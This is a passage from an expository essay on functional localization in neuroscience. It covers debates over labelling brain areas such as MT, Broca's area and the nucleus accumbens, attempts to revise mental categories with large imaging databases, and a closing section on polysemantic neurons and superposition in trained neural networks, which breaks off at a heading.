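Rathkopf proposes labels of the form "the function of brain area A is to transform signal S in manner W". W would be a mathematical function that depends on the area's microscopic anatomy. The description of S could include which sense the signal came from and where another area uses it, so two areas with the same microscopic anatomy could still have different functions. The formula doesn't mention a task, which Rathkopf thinks suits the brain because most of its activity seems to serve its own internal demands. The resting human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, and momentary demands increase the brain's consumption by only about 5%. Most of the brain's energy use therefore doesn't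 depend on the current task, but these figures don't establish what that energy is for.

As an example of the approach, Rathkopf cites a theory by Levy, Hocking and Wu, who call the hippocampus an "associator of last resort". On their account, it links input patterns that are too statistically dissimilar for other regions to associate. Its ability to do this depends on measurable anatomical features, such as how densely its cells connect and how strongly they inhibit one another. The label applies across tasks, but it could prove false in many ways. For instance, other regions might form the same associations, or a model with realistic connections might fail to form them. So a computational label can avoid Klein's objection, provided that the region performs one distinctive computation.

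The middle temporal area (MT) is a good test case because researchers have built many mathematical models of its cells. This visual area is best known for processing motion, and each cell responds most strongly to a particular direction and speed. But the cells also respond to depth, partly by using binocular disparity, the small difference between the images in the two eyes.

In *Computational neuroscience and localized neural function*, Burnston (2016) argues that each model of MT describes some aspect of what the area does, and that together the models do not describe a single computation. For example, one model accounts for the responses of MT cells to films with extra moving objects inserted, but it does not cover responses to depth because the films contained no binocular disparity. Two earlier models dealt with motion, and their creators acknowledged that extending them further would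 require more investigation and explicit additions.

Modellers could look for a more general computation that covers both motion and depth. The most general candidates are canonical computations, such as normalization, in which a cell's response is divided by the combined activity of a group of cells. But canonical computations may occur in virtually every part of the brain, so they would not distinguish MT from other areas. Burnston points out that Rathkopf uses the same argument against very general task descriptions, without considering that it might apply to his own proposal.

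Rathkopf's formula gives a partial answer, since two areas that normalize different signals for different destinations have different functions. But the formula still depends on context through its variable S, because the signal that reaches MT depends on whether the animal is looking at something that moves. Barack (2024) notes in *Context and Neural Function* that even a purely mathematical description of what the area is doing must therefore include its current input.

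Burnston's evidence comes from one area, MT, and the models available at the time, so it cannot rule out a single computation for that area. He allows that researchers might one day agree on one, though he doubts it. Even if they did, he argues, they would still need to know the context to explain what MT does in a particular case, just as the mechanic needs to know the valve timing.

### Tying the label to a context

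Klein's alternative is to keep specific labels and restrict where researchers may use them. He sets out the permitted inference as an argument:

1. The function of region R in context C is F.
2. R is active in context C′.
3. C′ falls under C.
4. Therefore, the function of R in C′ is F.

The argument is valid, so its conclusion must be true if its premises are. Klein requires only that the new context fall under the old one, because contexts can be broader or narrower. Reading the word "dog" is a case of reading an alphabetic word, which is a case of reading. If the fusiform region identifies word forms whenever people read, it does so when they read "dog". If people are instead naming a patch of colour, the third premise is false and the argument supports no conclusion about the region.

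Restricting the context makes reverse inference safer, but the improvement need not come from the brain data. In the opening section's invented example, one task in five involved reading, and activity in the region raised the chance of reading to 36%. Now suppose a researcher looks only at experiments with printed characters, half of which involve reading, and the region is still active in 90% of reading tasks and 40% of the others. The chance becomes 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.20), or 69%. The increase from 36% comes entirely from the higher share of reading tasks, which the researcher already knew.

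Area MT is a strong case for contextual labels. More than 93% of its cells respond differently depending on an object's rough distance, and many respond to distance even when nothing is moving. The cells' preferred distances are independent of their preferred motion. Researchers can't divide MT into a motion part and a distance part, as they might with Broca's area, because the same cells respond to both.

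Burnston therefore describes an area's function as a list, with each entry tied to a context. MT signals motion in some contexts, the distance of objects in others, and the slant of a surface in others. These lists still differ between areas. The nearby visual area V4 also responds to moving edges, colour and depth, but in different circumstances. Unlike MT, it can represent a curved surface that bulges towards the viewer.

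Some philosophers conclude from this kind of variation that researchers cannot explain the brain by dividing it into parts and finding out what each part does. In *Getting over Atomism*, Burnston replies that the variation refutes only what he calls atomism, the version of this strategy that expects to match each part with exactly one function. Researchers who give up that expectation can still say what each part contributes, and when.

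Rathkopf has a different worry about lists, which concerns functions he calls "task-bound". A function is task-bound if researchers ascribe it to an anatomically defined area and its description has to mention the behavioural task in a type of experiment. By 1984, one specialist had counted 20 theories of what the hippocampus does, and each suited the experiments that had produced it. Rats without a working hippocampus cannot remember the position of a platform hidden under cloudy water, so some researchers concluded that the hippocampus stores a spatial map. Experiments with odours led others to say that it draws inferences from learned associations.

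These theories contradict one another if the hippocampus has only one function. Rathkopf argues that if it has many, the list of them has no end, because an experimenter can always invent another task. Nobody could know that the list was complete, and a long list would not give the compact insight that the discovery about myelin did.

Burnston accepts that the list of an area's functions stays open, but he thinks it can still guide research. When researchers study an area in a new context, they can start by assuming that it does something it is known to do elsewhere. They may find that this is right, that the area contributes nothing there, or that it does something new, which they can then add to the list. Individual entries are easy to test, but the list as a whole is harder to refute because any surprising result can become another entry. A very general label has the same weakness, because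 it already covers any result.

Barack proposes a compromise that distinguishes what a region can do from what it is doing. When a monkey looks at a motionless scene, MT has no motion to signal, but it keeps the ability to do so. Barack compares this to a speaker who still knows the language after a slip of the tongue. On his view, researchers can attribute both abilities to MT in every context, and the context determines which one it exercises.

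The nucleus accumbens is a harder case because some sites in it seem to have opposite functions in different surroundings. In a 2008 experiment, Reynolds and Berridge injected rats there with a substance that disrupts excitatory signals, then put them in a quiet, home-like place or a noisy one. At many sites between the front and back ends of the region, the injection could produce eating and drinking in the quiet place and fearful behaviour in the noisy one, but sites at the two ends did not switch.

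Barack includes the circumstances in each ability. A site can produce desire in quiet surroundings and fear in noisy ones, and it has both abilities wherever the rat is. This avoids the contradiction of saying that the site produces desire and also produces fear instead of desire. Barack also separates these circumstances from the brain state that gives a region its abilities. A noisy room changes only which ability the site exercises, whereas opioid addiction may change the region itself.

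This distinction is useful for studying learning or brain damage, but it helps less in deciding how to label a healthy region. The label "able to produce desire in quiet places and fear in noisy ones" is permanent, but it still lists contexts. A researcher would still have to discover what the region does in each one, as on Burnston's view.

### Regions that differ in kind

A single policy may not suit every region. In *The Brain's Heterogeneous Functional Landscape* (2015), McCaffrey argues that brain areas, like genes and organs, have multiple functions in different ways, and that researchers need different strategies for them. Hensel's commentary *Poetic justice* (2015) lists the possibilities McCaffrey has in mind: an area may contain subregions that each have a specific function, perform one function for several networks, or perform several functions in several networks.

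If Fedorenko and her colleagues are right, Broca's area contains distinct parts and needs new boundaries. A general label would suit the storage circuit that Penner-Wilger and Anderson propose in the angular gyrus, because it would have one function with several uses. A contextual label is better for a site in the middle of the nucleus accumbens, because a general label such as "produces motivated behaviour" would leave out whether the rat eats or cowers.

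Hensel disputes McCaffrey's claim that each mapping strategy reveals a different kind of multifunctional area. Researchers risk finding whatever their strategy assumes, because they can make several functions look like one by describing them generally enough, or make one look like several by using sufficiently specific descriptions.

Burnston's discussion of MT suggests a stricter test, which is to fit a model to an area's responses in one context and see whether it predicts responses in another without additions. Models of MT's responses to motion fail this test for its responses to depth. The superior colliculus, a midbrain structure, might pass. Some of its cells help to direct both eye movements and visual attention, and Barack suggests that in both cases they might compute how valuable it is to orient towards a particular place. If so, a model fitted to eye movements should also predict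 the cells' activity when an animal shifts its attention without moving its eyes. A general label that passed such a test would deserve more confidence than one that only fitted past results.

Hensel also argues that Klein misrepresented Price and Friston, and that his view does not really conflict with theirs. This seems partly right, since Price and Friston did say that what a region does depends on the areas it interacts with. But Klein mainly objects to their wish to get rid of specific labels. He sees no reason why a true general description should make the specific ones false or useless. "Converts a signal into frequencies" and "finds detail that the program can discard" can both be true of the same routine.

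### Deciding which contexts are the same

The third premise of Klein's argument is the hardest to establish. To use a contextual label in a new experiment, a researcher must already know that the new task belongs with the old ones. This requires a classification of tasks, and if the classification is wrong, the inference will be wrong. For example, researchers who disagree about whether the card-sorting task measures working memory or task switching would also disagree about which contextual label applies.

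The difficulty is less serious in studies of perception, where contexts can be physical. An experimenter can change an object's speed, colour or distance without a theory of what mental processes exist. But researchers still have to choose which physical contexts matter. Burnston recounts that by 1983 researchers had noticed that disparity influences MT cells. They gave various reasons for thinking that this influence had nothing to do with seeing depth, and mentioned it mostly in footnotes and asides. MT could still look like an area for motion alone, partly because researchers had already decided which of its responses counted.

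In studies of language or reasoning, researchers have no comparable physical measure of how similar two tasks are. For example, part of the frontal lobe responds differently when people process the grammar of a second language than when they process that of their first. Klein explains that the brain may represent the two languages differently, or the same circuit may handle both but work less efficiently for the second. As with faces and houses, the interpretation depends on whether the researcher counts the two languages as one context or two.

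Klein responds by defining a region's context as the network of regions it is working with, and the task only stands in for that network. Researchers can then check their classification of tasks by seeing whether those they consider similar activate similar networks. In his example, moral decisions activate a fairly stable set of regions across many experiments, and the same set is active when people imagine themselves in someone else's position. Klein concludes that moral reasoning is a special case of this broader kind of social thinking. He therefore interprets differences between types of moral dilemma as different demands on one network, and rejects the suggestion that each type has its own pathway.

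This conclusion itself relies on a reverse inference, from activity in a network to a kind of thinking. That inference is more secure than one from a single region only if the network has fewer uses than the region, and this network may have many. Its regions overlap with the default mode network, which is more active when people are not pursuing a particular goal. Researchers also need a standard for how much two patterns of activity may differ before they count as two networks, and different standards will produce different contexts.

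Klein regards such informal comparisons as a first step and puts more hope in large-scale analyses, such as a study by Lenartowicz and colleagues that compared the activity patterns of supposed components of cognitive control. *Cognitive Ontologies, Task Ontologies, and Explanation in Cognitive Neuroscience* (Burnston, 2022) describes the growing use of databases and machine learning to draw conclusions from many imaging experiments at once. Researchers can use these methods to find distinctions between tasks that make no difference to brain activity. But Lenartowicz and colleagues first sorted the experiments by the mental process each was supposed to involve, as Anderson did with his eleven domains.

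## Can brain data supply better mental categories?

Some researchers use brain data to revise the list of mental processes, instead of only matching existing labels to regions. They collect activity maps from many experiments and train a program to identify the mental process from the map alone. If the program can tell two processes apart, both stay on the list. If it often confuses them, researchers may merge them, and if it cannot recognize a process at all, they may drop it. Krickel and Goddu, in *Cognitive Ontology in Terms of Cognitive Homology*, call revisions of existing categories incremental, in contrast to radical approaches, which discard the existing categories and build new ones, usually starting from the brain.

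### Telling mental processes apart

A single experiment compares too few tasks to supply better mental categories. In *From Brain Maps to Cognitive Ontologies*, Poldrack and Yarkoni (2016) point out that even a test that perfectly isolated working memory could not show what else activates the same region, so researchers have to pool many studies. In *Large-scale automated synthesis of human functional neuroimaging data*, Yarkoni, Poldrack and colleagues (2011) automated much of this work by using text mining to link mental terms in articles to the brain activity the articles report.

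In 2009, Russell Poldrack, Yaroslav Halchenko and Stephen Hanson tested whether a program could identify tasks from the brain activity of people it had not been trained on. They used scans of 130 people and eight tasks, including reading, judging rhymes, taking risks and holding back a response. The program was right 80.8% of the time, compared with about 13% for guessing. It was still right 50.8% of the time when it could use only voxels that became less active during the tasks, so these areas also help identify the task. In a later test with 26 tasks and 338 people, accuracy was 47%, compared with about 4% for guessing.

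To get from tasks to mental processes, the three researchers trained a neural network that had to compress each map into six numbers before naming the task. They also had a table of the mental concepts that each task was thought to involve. Combining this table with the tasks' scores on the six dimensions gave each concept a score on each dimension:

(concepts × tasks) · (tasks × dimensions) = (concepts × dimensions)

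The tasks' scores come from the scans, but people have to write the table that matches tasks to concepts. If they are wrong about which processes a task involves, the concepts will get the wrong scores even if the program identifies tasks accurately.

The Cognitive Atlas is a public database that records judgements of this kind. It has separate entries for tasks and mental concepts, and contributors can add claims that a task measures a concept. For example, the entry for *color-word stroop with task switching* gives the timing of each part of the task, but nobody has yet added a claim about what the task measures. Keeping tasks and concepts separate lets researchers agree on what participants did while disagreeing about which mental process it involved.

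The Atlas also gives researchers common labels for training neural networks. In *Comprehensive decoding mental processes from Web repositories of functional brain images*, Menuet, Meudec and colleagues (2022) labelled tens of thousands of images from NeuroVault, a public repository, with Atlas concepts that appeared in the accompanying text. They then trained neural networks to predict these labels and tested the networks on new studies. Accurate predictions mean that the networks have learned how researchers label images, but those labels may not describe what people's minds were doing.

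Agatha Lenartowicz and her colleagues used this approach to question particular categories within cognitive control, the ability to direct one's thoughts and actions towards a goal. Figdor (2011) recounts in *Semantics and Metaphysics in Informatics* that they chose four supposed components whose names often appear in articles alongside "cognitive control": response selection, response inhibition, working memory and task switching. They tested whether the patterns of activity in imaging studies of each, taken from the BrainMap database, predicted the label. Response selection was the most distinctive, while task switching was hard to tell from the others. They concluded that labels like "task switching" might name processes that are "manifest only in the minds of cognitive scientists".

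A later experiment also did not clearly separate task switching from working memory. *Characterising the unity and diversity of executive functions* compared several control tasks within the same people and found no significant difference in brain activity between switching and updating, which means replacing the contents of working memory as new items arrive. This is weaker evidence than a positive finding would be, because the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference. Switching did activate part of the right parietal cortex more than inhibition did.

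Even if task switching and working memory produced identical brain activity, that would not prove they are the same process. Someone who switches between tasks has to remember which rule currently applies, so working memory may be one part of switching. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) interpret similar patterns of activity this way in *Task switching involves working memory*. Merging the two categories would lose the distinction between a process and one of its parts.

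Figdor explains the poor result for task switching differently. She thinks that when nobody can predict a label from brain activity, the most likely reason is that researchers have applied it to a mixed collection of tasks. They would then need to sort the tasks better before deciding whether the process exists. Brain scans may also fail to detect real differences. In the visual word form area, for instance, a program given only the overall level of activity might have missed the separate populations of cells for print and speech.

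A program can also succeed for the wrong reason. Poldrack and Yarkoni point out that the longer a brain region is active, the larger its fMRI signal will probably be, whatever the cause. Two tasks that demand the same mental process may therefore produce different maps because one takes longer.

### Building new categories

In 2015, Thomas Yeo and colleagues analysed 10,449 experiments from BrainMap, which covered 83 types of task. They assumed that a task engages several hidden components, each of which activates several regions. In their model, the chance that a task produces activity at a given place in the brain is

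p(place | task) = Σ p(place | component) p(component | task)

where the sum runs over all the components. Neither probability on the right is known in advance. The method finds the values that best account for the recorded activity, and the team settled on 12 components.

In scans of 1,000 people at rest, regions specialized for the same component tended to rise and fall in activity together, although the resting data were not used to define the components. But many regions in the frontal and parietal cortex took part in several components. Replacing the usual categories with ones fitted to the data therefore did not eliminate pluripotent regions.

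Elizabeth Beam and colleagues (2021) derived six domains from the text of nearly 20,000 articles and the brain activity those articles reported. Each domain consists of a circuit of brain structures and the mental functions associated with it. Several of the domains were missing from the leading framework in neuroscience, and others combined functions in new ways. When the team tested the domains on articles they had kept out of the analysis, the links between structures and functions held up better than links based on the dominant frameworks in neuroscience and psychiatry.

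This is good evidence that the new grouping is more useful than its rivals for summarizing the imaging literature, because it could have failed the test on held-out articles. But the method only regroups terms for mental functions that authors already use, so it cannot discover a process that nobody has named.

The two projects also arrived at different numbers of categories, but they used different data and methods, so neither number need be a fact about the mind. Bolt, Nomi and colleagues (2020), in *Ontological Dimensions of Cognitive-Neural Mappings*, suggest applying the same test to all such proposals: how well each proposed dimension explains observed differences in brain activity. This would let researchers compare ontologies that have nothing else in common, though it assumes that the purpose of a mental category is to explain brain activity.

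Sarah Genon and colleagues would start from a single region instead of the whole brain. As De Brigard and Gessell describe the method in *The mirage of big-data phrenology*, researchers choose a region, gather every available study that reports peak activity inside it, and work out which kinds of task activate it more often than its general level of activity would predict. The resulting profile resembles one of Anderson's functional fingerprints. The researchers then look for one computation that could underlie the whole profile. For the hippocampus, that computation would have to cover recollection, navigation and imagining alternative pasts, among other things.

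De Brigard and Gessell doubt that large databases can provide such one-to-one matches between regions and computations. They favour slower, piecemeal work that moves back and forth between mind and brain and clears up conceptual confusions. Pooling thousands of studies makes an estimate more precise, but it does not correct for a test that poorly measures the ability being studied. In one of their examples, researchers concluded from a single digit-span test that H.M., a famous patient with severe amnesia, had intact working memory, but the test does not measure everything that "working memory" covers.

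Genon's method also requires the researcher to fix the region's boundaries at the start. If Fedorenko and her colleagues are right that Broca's area has two neighbouring parts that do different things, a researcher who applied the method to the whole area would be looking for one computation that both parts share.

### The reification objection

In his 2014 book *After Phrenology*, Anderson proposed that neuroscientists revise their mental categories using brain activity across many tasks. McCaffrey and Machery reply in *The reification objection to bottom-up cognitive ontology revision* (2016) that this would treat mathematical abstractions as real psychological entities. They object to the use of dimension reduction, a set of methods that summarize many measurements with a few components. Stephen Jay Gould had made a similar complaint in *The Mismeasure of Man* about general intelligence,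 which psychologists extract from people's scores on many tests.

A small invented example shows why a component need not be a mental process. Suppose one task produces 3 units of activity in region A and 1 in region B, written (3, 1), and another produces (1, 3). Each row of the table gives two components that reproduce both patterns exactly.

| Components | Task with (3, 1) | Task with (1, 3) | Possible interpretation |
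|---|---|---|---|
| P = (1, 0), Q = (0, 1) | 3P + Q | P + 3Q | Each region has its own process, and both tasks use both processes |
| S = (1, 1), D = (1, −1) | 2S + D | 2S − D | Both tasks use one general process equally, and another process shifts activity between the regions |
| U = (3, 1), V = (1, 3) | U | V | Each task has its own process |

The data fit all three interpretations equally well. New data alone would not help, because every pair of components can produce the same patterns. Researchers can narrow the choice by assuming, for example, that processes only add activity. This rules out negative amounts of any component, and it rules out D, which lowers activity in region B. A new task that activated only region A would then also rule out U and V, since they can produce (1, 0) only if one of them is present in a negative amount. But this conclusion depends on the assumption, and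 some regions become less active during tasks.

Krickel and Goddu raise the same worry about Yeo's components, and say that anyone who derives categories this way must show that the categories are mental ones. The components' agreement with the resting scans suggests that they reflect something about how the brain is organized, but it does not show that each component corresponds to a mental process. Activity in several regions could rise and fall together because the regions share connections, even if they contribute different things to a task.

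Reification can also begin before the analysis, when researchers treat a category as real because data sorted by that category appear to confirm it. Burnston points out that the databases start from the mental functions researchers believed they were studying. Poldrack and Yarkoni found more than 1,800 papers whose title or abstract contained the phrase "working memory task". Researchers who use the phrase are making a theoretical claim that the task isolates a process called working memory, even though the phrase sounds like a description. In 99 of the abstracts, the task was the n-back, even though other work had seriously questioned whether the n-back measures working memory.

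A program trained to recognize "working memory" in studies labelled this way may only learn what n-back experiments have in common, such as a stream of digits and frequent button presses. Its success then wouldn't show that working memory is a single process. Yeo's analysis is less exposed to this problem because it grouped experiments by type of task rather than by the process they were supposed to measure, though somebody still had to decide which experiments belonged to the same type.

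Burnston also concludes that if analyses start with the existing categories and find that none has a distinct pattern in the brain, they show that something is wrong but not which new categories to adopt. This seems right for programs that predict existing labels. It is less fair to Beam's method, which proposed and tested specific new groupings, although it built them from existing terms.

Figdor notes that the problem may also be the list of brain parts. If researchers fixed the parts in advance, they cannot tell from activity patterns alone whether they have listed too few parts or too many mental processes. Dividing Broca's area, for example, reduced the apparent overlap between tasks without changing any mental category.

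### The cycle of kinds

Researchers might hope to avoid these problems by studying how the brain performs a task, not just where it is active. On this approach, two tasks measure the same capacity if and only if they use the same neural mechanism. Francken, Slors and Craver (2022), in *Cognitive ontology and the search for neural mechanisms*, argue that this approach is circular, and they call the circle the cycle of kinds.

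The operationalization problem is the difficulty of showing that a task measures the capacity it is meant to measure. In the stop-signal task, people prepare to press a key but must hold back if a signal appears. In the Simon task, people may have to press a button on the left in response to something on the right, which is slower because they tend to respond on the side where the thing appears. Researchers use both tasks to measure response inhibition. But the Simon task could also test how people select a response, and the two tasks seem similar partly because they feel as if they take a similar kind of effort. Researchers can't check whether the tasks measure response inhibition by comparing them with a task-free observation of it, because no such observation is possible.

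Comparing the mechanisms behind the two tasks raises the abstraction problem. No two mechanisms are identical cell for cell, so researchers must decide how much detail to ignore. For example, the brain uses expectations to make sense of unclear images. It might do this by suppressing the signals it expected, so that only surprises pass on to later stages, or by strengthening the expected signals against their competitors. These count as the same mechanism if the description says only that prediction helps perception, but as different mechanisms if it includes whether the expected signals are inhibited or excited.

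The abstraction problem also arises when researchers use programs to classify brain activity. With enough data, a program could probably distinguish an n-back task with digits from one with letters, but few researchers would conclude that the two versions measure different capacities. Researchers therefore need a reason to split a category beyond a program's ability to tell its members apart.

Researchers must also decide where a mechanism ends, a question Francken and colleagues call the boundary problem. An electromagnet does not attract iron without a power source, but it is unclear whether the power source is part of the magnet or a background condition. Similarly, if the brain strengthens an expected image until it is stronger than the alternatives, the signals for the alternatives could be part of the mechanism or only a background condition. Imaging researchers usually settle such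 questions by contrasting brain activity during two tasks. But to choose the tasks, they must already have a view about which capacities each one involves, so they face the operationalization problem again.

Francken and colleagues don't think this circle is vicious, because researchers don't have to return to exactly the same question. A new experiment can test a narrower point. In 2012, Peter Kok and colleagues used sounds to make people expect particular visual patterns, and their results favour the strengthening mechanism, at least for now. Similarly, people's feeling of heat guided the first attempts to measure temperature, even though nobody knew exactly what that feeling detected. Better measures and theories then developed together.

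If they are right, brain data can correct mental categories but cannot supply them without help from behaviour. Repeated correction might also settle on tasks, categories and mechanisms that fit together well, even though a very different set that nobody had tried would fit better. Francken and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and it is a reason to keep some radical projects going alongside the incremental ones.

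### Classifying tasks first

Several philosophers conclude that researchers should build a classification of tasks, called a task ontology, before they try to settle the list of mental processes. Tasks have the advantage that anyone can observe what participants see and do. Figdor contrasts cognitive neuroscience with genetics, where biologists can check what a term refers to by direct observation. Nobody can directly observe "response selection", so its scientific meaning depends on the tasks researchers use to measure it.

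Even the names of tasks are unreliable. *The cognitive paradigm ontology* (2012) notes that experiments described by the same name can differ greatly in their stimuli, instructions and required responses. Figdor wants each name to pick out tasks at one level of generality. She thinks a database that uses "Stroop" for any variation on naming coloured words is useless, just as a biological database would be if "cat" sometimes meant all mammals and sometimes only Siamese cats. She admits that there is still no agreed principle for deciding when two tasks are the same. A task ontology therefore has a version of the problem it is meant to solve, though researchers can at least inspect the task features they disagree about.

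Burnston has a more radical reason for starting with tasks. He proposes that the brain's processing of information for the task at hand explains behaviour directly, whereas the usual view is that mental functions such as memory exist in the brain and explain behaviour. On his account, there need be no fact about which mental function is taking place. Terms such as "memory" and "attention" are still useful because they suggest which differences between tasks might change how the brain processes information. For instance, thinking of a task as a memory task gives a researcher a reason to vary the delay between seeing an item and recalling it. If the delay makes a difference, the researcher has learned something about the brain, even if "memory" names no single process.

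*How to build a cognitive ontology* sets out a procedure that returns to mental concepts at the end. Researchers would:

1. Collect the tasks that published studies use to measure a concept.
2. Group the tasks by several criteria, such as similarity in brain activity, ratings by experts and the history of the tasks.
3. Combine the groupings, giving each criterion a weight that suits the purpose of the research.
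4. Test the combined grouping in the setting where they intend to use it.
5. Name the groups.

In a hypothetical example, sorting five working memory tasks by their history produces three groups. Giving more weight to brain data and expert ratings produces two, labelled working memory maintenance and working memory manipulation. Repeating digits in order would belong to maintenance, and repeating them backwards to manipulation.

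This procedure reduces the danger of reification, because a grouping that appears only in the brain data would be weighed against other evidence. However, the resulting categories depend heavily on the weights, and the proposal leaves the method for choosing them to future research. If two laboratories chose different weights and got different categories, the procedure would provide no way to show that either was wrong. Its author accepts this, and regards a category as valid if there is good reason to group its tasks together in a given setting.

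### Must mental categories match the brain?

In their projects, Lenartowicz, Yeo and Beam all assume that a good mental category will have a recognizable counterpart in the brain. Khalidi, in *Cognitive Ontology*, expects neuroscientists to keep finding correlations between mental functions and brain structures, but he denies that a mental category needs such a match to be valid.

Khalidi's alternative is a causal theory of kinds. A category is real if its members share properties that are systematically linked to other properties by cause and effect, so that scientists can predict more about something once they know its category. These links need not involve the thing's internal structure. On this view, task switching could qualify as a real category by helping to explain what people learn, what distracts them or which mistakes they make, even if no program could ever recognize it in a scan.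 Figdor makes a related point about genetics, where a standard vocabulary is useful even though traits and genes do not match one to one.

Behaviour alone can mislead. Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany, seemed to answer arithmetic problems, but he was responding to the questioner's unconscious movements. Classifying abilities only by the answers they produce would put Hans in the same category as a person doing sums. Francken and colleagues use the case to show why scientists care about underlying mechanisms, although they note that behavioural tests exposed the horse's method. Khalidi's theory can also separate Hans's ability from the person's, because the two have different causes and would fail in different circumstances.

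Krickel and Goddu propose classifying mental capacities by homology, as biologists classify body parts. Biologists count a human arm, a whale's flipper and a bat's wing as the same kind of limb despite their different uses, and they separate a dolphin's flipper from a shark's fin despite their similar use. Homology depends on shared ancestry and, on some recent accounts, on the mechanism that makes the part develop. Under the proposal, two capacities would be the same if the same kind of developmental mechanism produced them, and that mechanism would include the animal's interactions with its surroundings as well as its brain. Maps of brain activity would then be much less important than evidence about development and other species. Krickel and Goddu present this as the start of a research programme, which has yet to produce a revised list of capacities.

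If brain activity, behaviour and development can each support a different classification, perhaps no single one is correct. Pluralists accept that several may be valid for different purposes. *How to build a cognitive ontology* suggests that a clinician who wants to predict the course of Alzheimer's disease may need a different division of memory from a scientist who studies its basic mechanisms. The paper also denies that the mind has natural divisions to be discovered. Khalidi, who is more of a realist, thinks people's interests determine which causal patterns they study but not which ones exist.

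Francken and colleagues defend a form of pluralism that accepts only categories that respect the causes at work. They note that ignoring a real difference makes some predictions worse, while adding a distinction that makes no difference only complicates the theory. By that standard, a researcher who maps brain activity might reasonably merge task switching with working memory, while a clinician might keep them separate because they predict different difficulties in patients.

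## Why do single neurons in trained networks respond to unrelated things?

Interpretability researchers have mostly responded to polysemantic neurons by choosing a different part of the network to label, rather than by revising their categories. Their main reason is superposition, which would let separate patterns for cats and cars share a neuron.

### Finding polysemantic neurons

Researchers usually find polysemantic neurons by running a network on many images or texts, collecting the examples that activate each neuron most, and looking for distinct groups among them. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, think Nguyen and colleagues (2016) and Olah and colleagues (2017) were perhaps the first to explicitly identify such neurons, in image classifiers. Other teams later found them in language models. Neuroscientists call a similar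 pattern in nerve cells mixed selectivity.

Black and colleagues give one example from an image classifier and one from a language model. Neuron 233 in one layer of InceptionV1 responds to dog noses and metal poles, and perhaps to boats. A neuron in GPT-2 Medium responds strongly to commas in lists, but also to adjectives such as "small", "lame" and "tired", and to prepositions such as "of" and "in".

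The inputs that activate a neuron most strongly are, on their own, weak evidence about what it does. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues compared neurons with random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons, and found coherent patterns among the top inputs about equally often for both. *Understanding AI from the Inside* therefore sets a stricter standard, under which a neuron is polysemantic if it responds strongly to two distinct concepts and changing its activation affects the network's behaviour in relation to both.

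It is hard to say how common these neurons are. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that many neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1 clearly correspond to one feature, such as a curve, but that single-feature neurons seem rare in large language models. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) selected the 30% of neurons in the language model GPT-2 with the highest activations for each class of text in a dataset, then measured how much the selections overlapped. The overlap was more than 60% on IMDB, a collection of film reviews sorted into positive and negative.

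This figure does not measure how many neurons resemble the one for dog noses and poles. The study counted a neuron as polysemantic if it was among the most active for more than one class, even if the classes were related. Positive and negative film reviews have a lot in common, so a neuron that responded only to talk about actors could qualify. Some overlap would also occur by chance, since two random selections of 30% of the neurons would share about 30% of their members.

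A word with several meanings can also make a neuron seem to respond to unrelated concepts when it is responding to the word itself. For example, a neuron might respond to "bank" in sentences about both money and rivers. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that earlier work on polysemantic neurons overlooked this possibility.

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) describes a case where features are unrelated in a clear sense: they occur independently and do not interact in the process that generates the data. Researchers can guarantee this only when they generate the data themselves, so much of the theory comes from small artificial models.

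### Three features in two neurons

The activations of a layer with two neurons are a pair of numbers, which we can draw as an arrow on a plane with one axis for each neuron. On the superposition account, each feature has its own direction in this plane. If fᵢ is the strength of feature i and wᵢ is its direction, the layer's activation is the sum

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

A later layer can estimate how strongly a feature is present by taking the dot product of h and wᵢ, which measures how far the activation extends in that feature's direction. If the directions are perpendicular, one feature does not affect the estimate of another. But a plane can hold only two mutually perpendicular directions, so a third feature's direction must overlap with at least one of the others.

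Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through an example with three feature directions at 120 degrees to one another. Suppose the features are "cat", "car" and "tree", with directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Each direction has length 1, and the dot product of any two is −0.5. When only a cat is present, at strength 1, the readout for "cat" is 1 and the other two are −0.5. Those two should be 0, and this error is called interference. A rectifier, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes it.

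| Present at strength 1 | Activation of the two neurons | Readouts for cat, car, tree | After the rectifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Cat and car | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Cat, car and tree | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The network recovers a feature exactly when it is the only one present, and recovers each at half its true strength when two are present. When all three are present, their directions cancel out, and no method could distinguish the result from that of a picture with none of the features.

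The arrangement is therefore useful only if features rarely occur together. Suppose each is present with probability p, independently of the others and always at strength 1, and we add up the squared errors for the three features. If the network gave "cat" and "car" perpendicular directions and always treated "tree" as absent, its error would be 1 whenever a tree was present, or p on average. In the triangular arrangement, the error is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 when exactly two features are present and 3 when all three are, so the average is

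0.5 × 3p²(1 − p) + 3p³ = 1.5p²(1 + p)

If each feature is present 1% of the time, the triangle's average error is about 0.00015, compared with 0.01 for ignoring trees. If each is present half the time, the triangle's error is larger, at 0.56 compared with 0.5. The two errors are equal when each feature is present about 46% of the time. Features that are usually absent are called sparse, and the sparser they are, the less error results from letting them share dimensions.

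Suppose a researcher examines the neurons in this layer one at a time. The first neuron's activation is 1 for a cat and −0.5 for a car or a tree. The second's is 0.87 for a car, −0.87 for a tree and 0 for a cat. Both neurons respond to more than one feature, even though each feature has its own direction. Rotating the directions would not prevent this, because every feature must affect at least one neuron. With three features and two neurons, at least one neuron must respond to at least two features.

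Some rotations produce a neuron that closely resembles the cat-and-car neuron in the opening section. If a neuron's axis lay halfway between "cat" and "car", its activation would be 0.5 for either one and −1 for a tree. A rectifier would set the negative value to zero, so the neuron would respond to cats and cars but not to trees.

Real layers have room for far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. The tighter limit is on how many features can be present at once. According to Shi and colleagues, if later layers read every feature with one fixed linear operation, the number of neurons needed grows almost as the square of the number of features present at once.

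### Experiments with toy models

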